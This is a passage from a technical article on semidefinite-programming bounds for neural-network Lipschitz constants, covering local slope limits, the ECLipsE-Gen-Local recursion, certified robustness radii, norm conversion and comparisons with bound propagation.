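| 8, 8 | 79.2 | 104.7 | 32% | 79.0 |
| 20, 20 | 349.7 | 479.5 | 37% | 290.1 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | timed out | 429.1 | – | 94.1 |

Some of this excess may have other causes. LipMIP works on a bounded region, while LipSDP covers all inputs, and the results table does not list the norm used for each figure.

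Sampled values can also underestimate the exact constant. In the third network, the best one was 17% too low. For the deepest network, Nazarov and colleagues describe LipSDP's bound as at least 356% too high, but they compare it with a sampled lower bound. If both figures use the same norm and region, LipSDP's bound is at most 356% above the exact constant.

A tighter description of relu reduces this loss. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses the fact that for $w = \mathrm{relu}(v)$, the numbers $1$, $w$ and $w - v$ are never negative, and $w(w - v) = 0$. Any copositive quadratic form in these numbers is therefore a valid constraint, and the product $w(w - v)$ can be added with a weight of either sign. Because the constant 1 is included, the biases no longer cancel. The paper also gives a test that can prove that a computed bound is exact.

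### Narrower slopes in a region

If the inputs stay in a bounded region, each neuron's pre-activation stays in a bounded interval. A relu neuron whose pre-activation stays positive has slope 1 throughout the region, and one whose pre-activation stays negative has slope 0. Only neurons whose pre-activation can change sign need the full slope interval $[0, 1]$. For smooth activation functions, the slope limits are the smallest and largest derivatives on the pre-activation's interval. Hashemi and colleagues put each neuron's limits $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ into the LipSDP matrix. The resulting bound holds for every pair of inputs in the region.

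Narrower slope limits never worsen the best bound the LMI can give, but the multipliers have to change with them. For a single ReLU neuron with unit weights, the interval $[0,1]$ and a multiplier of 1 give a gain bound of 1. For slopes in $[0.5, 1]$, the same multiplier gives a bound of $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$, and only a multiplier of 2 restores the bound of 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* wrongly keeps the multipliers fixed in its proof of monotonicity, although its conclusion is correct.

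When both limits equal the same slope $s$, the constraint becomes $-2(\Delta w - s\,\Delta v)^2 \ge 0$, which forces $\Delta w = s\,\Delta v$. The left side is always zero for the actual neuron, so Hashemi and colleagues allow the constraint's multiplier to have either sign.

The small network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ is constant for inputs above 1, so its local constant there is 0. Take inputs between 2 and 4. The two pre-activations lie in $[2, 4]$ and $[1, 3]$, so both neurons are always on. With both multipliers equal to 1, the quadratic form of the local LMI is

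$$\gamma^2(\Delta x)^2 - (\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)^2 + 2(\Delta w_1 - \Delta x)^2 + 2(\Delta w_2 - \Delta x)^2 = \gamma^2(\Delta x)^2 + (\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2 - 2\Delta x)^2 .$$

This is nonnegative even for $\gamma = 0$. The global LMI cannot give a bound below 1 because it must also cover inputs between 0 and 1.

Local bounds can also tighten a global one. For $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$, LipSDP gives a bound of 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Cutting the input line at $x = 0.5$ closes this gap. To the left of the cut, $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ is always off, so the slope lies between $-1$ and 0. To the right, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is always on, so the slope is $2s_2 - 1$, where $s_2 \in [0, 1]$ is the slope of $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, and it lies between $-1$ and 1. Both pieces therefore have a bound of 1. Any step across the cut is a step in one piece followed by a step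 in the other, so 1 is also a global bound. Branch-and-bound verifiers split relu neurons in a similar way, but the number of pieces can double with every neuron they split.

### Finding the intervals

Hashemi and colleagues start from a box around an input $c$ in which each entry can change by at most $\varepsilon$. The first pre-activations then lie in

$$W_1 c + b_1 \pm \varepsilon\,|W_1|\,\mathbf 1 ,$$

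where $|W_1|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. For each later layer, they enclose every activation function between two straight lines on its interval. A positive weight takes the upper line when computing an upper bound, and a negative weight takes the lower one.

Each step uses only the previous layer's intervals, so it does not account for how neurons vary together. In the small network on $[2, 4]$, the difference between the two hidden neurons is always 1, but the interval calculation gives $[-1, 3]$. A neuron that receives this difference would count as one that can switch.

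The method was tested on a digit classifier with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 ReLU neurons, trained to resist changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. For one test image, the global bound was 14.38 and the local bound was 6.75. Using the local bound raised the certified change per pixel from 0.0277 to 0.0589. On random tanh networks, the local bound approached the global one as the box of inputs it covered grew.

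The same constraints can certify a controller near its equilibrium. For a ReLU network controlling a system with two states, each restricted to $[-5, 5]$, Hashemi and colleagues found an ellipse that trajectories never leave once they are inside it. The LMI was feasible only for boxes extending up to 0.669 in each direction, so the guarantee covers a small part of the allowed states.

### Local slopes in the layer recursion

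*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* finds the intervals and the gain bound in a single pass. The region is a Euclidean ball with centre $c$ and radius $r$. As in ECLipsE, $X_{k-1}$ is the rescaled metric of the previous layer, and the diagonal entries of $F_k = W_k X_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top$ are squared gain bounds from the input to each pre-activation. Neuron $i$'s pre-activation therefore stays within

$$v_{k,i}(c) \pm r\sqrt{F_{k,ii}} ,$$

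where $v_{k,i}(c)$ is its value at the centre. These intervals give the slope limits. With $D_k^-$ and $D_k^+$ for the diagonal matrices of lower and upper limits, the recursion is

$$\hat X_{k-1} = X_{k-1} + 2\,W_k^\top D_k^- \Lambda_k D_k^+ W_k ,$$

$$X_k = 2\Lambda_k - \Lambda_k (D_k^- + D_k^+)\, W_k \hat X_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top (D_k^- + D_k^+)\Lambda_k .$$

For limits of 0 and 1, the extra term vanishes and this is the earlier recursion.

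If no neuron in a layer can switch, the layer is linear on the region, and the algorithm merges it with the next one. For the small network on $[2, 4]$, merging gives $W_2W_1 = 0$ and a bound of 0. If only some neurons are fixed, their multipliers can grow without limit, which causes numerical problems. In the experiments, the algorithm sets these multipliers to 100 times the average of the other multipliers. It also checks each matrix condition after the solver finishes and uses a simpler formula if the check fails.

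Of the three variants, Acc uses one multiplier per neuron and Fast uses one per layer, and both solve a small SDP for each layer. The third, CF, uses a closed formula, but first lowers every positive lower slope limit to 0. For ReLU, CF therefore takes into account neurons that are always off but not those that are always on, unless every neuron in the layer is fixed in one of these states and the algorithm has already merged the layer with the next one.

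The next table shows bounds for a random leaky ReLU network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The network's product bound is $3.07 \times 10^{10}$, and the gradient norm at the centre of the ball is 0.00154.

| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.8 \times 10^6$ | $2.2 \times 10^6$ | $2.1 \times 10^7$ |
| 1 | $9.4 \times 10^5$ | $1.8 \times 10^6$ | $1.8 \times 10^7$ |
| 1/5 | $8.5 \times 10^4$ | $6.6 \times 10^5$ | $1.2 \times 10^7$ |
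| 1/25 | 0.0090 | $6.8 \times 10^4$ | $6.0 \times 10^6$ |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | $2.7 \times 10^6$ |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | $6.0 \times 10^5$ |

At the smallest radius, Acc and Fast match the gradient norm at the centre. That norm is a lower bound on the local constant, so both are exact to the digits shown. Acc's bound falls by a factor of about nine million between radii 1/5 and 1/25, probably because narrow intervals fix the slopes in early layers, which keeps $F_k$ small and later intervals narrow, while a few neurons that can switch widen all the intervals after them.

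Larger networks with ELU (a smooth relative of relu) show the same split. For a ball of radius 1 and 60 layers of 120 neurons, Acc gave a bound of $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ in 928 seconds. LipSDP-Neuron, applied to the network in pieces, gave a global bound of 360 in 1,395 seconds. With 100 neurons per layer, however, Acc gave 6,496 in 1,109 seconds, and LipSDP-Neuron gave 5,743 in 962 seconds on three parallel workers.

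A local bound from a greedy method can be looser than a global bound from a full SDP. Acc's local bound was larger than LipSDP-Neuron's global bound on 11 of the 20 small relu networks. When compute allows, it makes sense to calculate both and keep the smaller.

Two slope formulas printed in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* are wrong and could produce invalid bounds. For tanh on $[-1, 2]$, the printed upper limit is 0.42, but the slope at 0 is 1. For ELU, the printed lower limit is too high for negative inputs. With ELU's usual setting, this limit would make every neuron linear and the bounds independent of the radius. The reported bounds vary with the radius, so the experiments must have used other limits.

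### What a certificate says

With a global bound $\gamma$ and a gap $g$ between the top two scores, no Euclidean perturbation shorter than $g/(\sqrt2\,\gamma)$ changes the predicted class. A local bound $\gamma_r$ only applies within its ball, so the certified radius is

$$\min\Big(r,\ \frac{g}{\sqrt2\,\gamma_r}\Big) .$$

A small ball gives a small $\gamma_r$ but caps the certified radius at $r$, so one tries several balls and keeps the largest certified radius. Within that radius, the predicted class is guaranteed not to change, whether or not it is correct.

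*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* applies this to a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, trained with a penalty on its gradients. Over 20 images, the mean certified radius was 0.0122 with local bounds and 0.0020 with the product bound of 236. An attack with perturbations of length 0.5, about 40 times the larger radius, succeeded on 4.25% of test images. For most images, there is therefore a wide range of perturbation sizes at which the attack fails but the bounds do not certify robustness.

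### Other norms and small margins

A Euclidean certificate of radius $r$ also covers changes of up to $\varepsilon = r/\sqrt n$ in every pixel value, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. The factor $\sqrt n$ is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

Part of this loss is avoidable. Luo and colleagues define Lipschitz constants that use different norms for input and output, and a change to the LMI bounds such a constant directly. Replace the input metric $\gamma^2 I$ with a diagonal matrix whose entries $t_i$ are free. Then

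$$\|\Delta f\|^2 \le \sum_i t_i (\Delta x_i)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \sum_i t_i ,$$

and minimising $\sum_i t_i$ is still an SDP. For a network that computes $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ and ignores its other inputs, this gives a bound of $\varepsilon$ on the output change, where conversion gives $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. For $\mathrm{relu}\big((x_1 + \dots + x_n)/\sqrt n\big)$, both give $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, and that is the true worst case. The factor then reflects real sensitivity to many small changes that add up.

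A small score gap leads to a small certified radius. One of the 20 images of digits had a gap of about 0.014 and a certified radius of 0.0013. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't help, because it scales the gap and the gain by the same factor. Sometimes the small radius is accurate, because the image lies close to a decision boundary.

### Whether a small constant costs accuracy

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), Huster, Chiang and Chadha concluded that the Lipschitz constant could help make networks robust, but that the methods then available for computing it had serious limitations.

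The function $|x|$ shows how a loose bound can restrict what a network learns. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. Suppose a relu network with one hidden layer computes it, with incoming weights $a_i$ and outgoing weights $w_i$. Neurons with positive $a_i$ have to produce slope 1 for large $x$, and those with negative $a_i$ have to produce slope $-1$ at the other end. Hence

$$\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\| \ge \sum_i |w_i a_i| \ge 2 ,$$

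and a product bound of 1 rules the function out. LipSDP certifies $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ with the exact constant, 1. Changing the activation function also works. A MaxMin layer between the weights $(1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ computes $|x|$, and both matrices have norm 1.

A small constant does not by itself reduce accuracy, since dividing all scores by $\gamma$ gives a network with a gain bound of 1 and the same predictions. A large gap relative to the gain, however, can conflict with accuracy. If two images with different labels are a distance $d$ apart, no classifier can label both correctly with certified radii that add up to more than $d$. If images of different classes in a collection are always at least $2r$ apart, one suitable function sets the score of each class to $r$ minus the distance to the nearest image of that class, or to zero if that is negative.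 The difference between any two scores then has Lipschitz constant at most 1, and every image in the collection gets a certified radius of $r$. This construction does not establish accuracy on new images or show that training would find such a network.

Networks trained to have low sensitivity bounds stayed accurate on easy datasets but lost accuracy on a harder one. The gradient penalty in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* lowered the local bounds while test accuracy stayed at 98% or more, and Kuang and colleagues also reached 98% on digits under tight limits. On CIFAR-10, however, the AlexNet of Rahnama and co-authors reached only 44% accuracy with every spectral norm held to 1, compared with 74% under looser limits. That experiment limited the product bound, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a tighter bound would have preserved.

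### Changes that are not small

Many harmful changes to an input have a large Euclidean length. If shifting a digit by one pixel turns 50 pixels from black to white or back, the change has length $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$, hundreds of times the radii above. A sticker on a road sign or a new camera angle also makes a large change.

The method can cover some of these changes by using a different input. For changes in brightness, the input is the amount $t$ added to every pixel. The first weight matrix becomes the single column $W_1\mathbf 1$, and the LMI bounds the gain with respect to $t$. This works for any change that is linear in a few parameters. It doesn't work for rotations, because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle, or for changes that nobody has described mathematically, because there is no input to bound.

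### Scale and bound propagation

The largest image classifiers with reported SDP-based bounds are ImageNet models, to which Wang, Hu and co-authors applied LipDiff. The deepest networks analysed with the methods covered here have 5,000 layers of 50 neurons each, and Wang and colleagues analysed them in feedback loops. Neither result shows that useful certificates exist at that scale. Nazarov and colleagues say that leading implementations are practical only for shallow networks with hundreds of neurons per hidden layer. In their own test with a 60-second limit, LipSDP handled nine hidden layers of 64 neurons, and LipMIP handled three.

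Bound propagation is the main alternative for certifying individual inputs. It bounds every neuron between linear functions, as in the interval calculation above, and carries these bounds to the output. It can then check whether the predicted class keeps the highest score, without computing a Lipschitz constant. The result holds for one input region, so each new image needs a new calculation, whereas a global gain bound applies to all images.

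Hashemi and colleagues compared the two approaches by bounding the local Lipschitz constant of a random ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Their local SDP gave smaller bounds than FastLip, a bound-propagation method, and LipLP, a linear relaxation of LipMIP. The network was small enough for LipMIP to compute the exact constant. They report no running times, and results on a random network with two inputs are weak evidence about image classifiers.

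*SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines SDP relaxations with bound propagation. It describes SDP relaxations as the preferred choice for Euclidean perturbations because they are tight, but says they do not scale to medium-sized or large networks. It therefore uses an SDP relaxation to derive tighter linear bounds, then propagates them through the network in the usual way.
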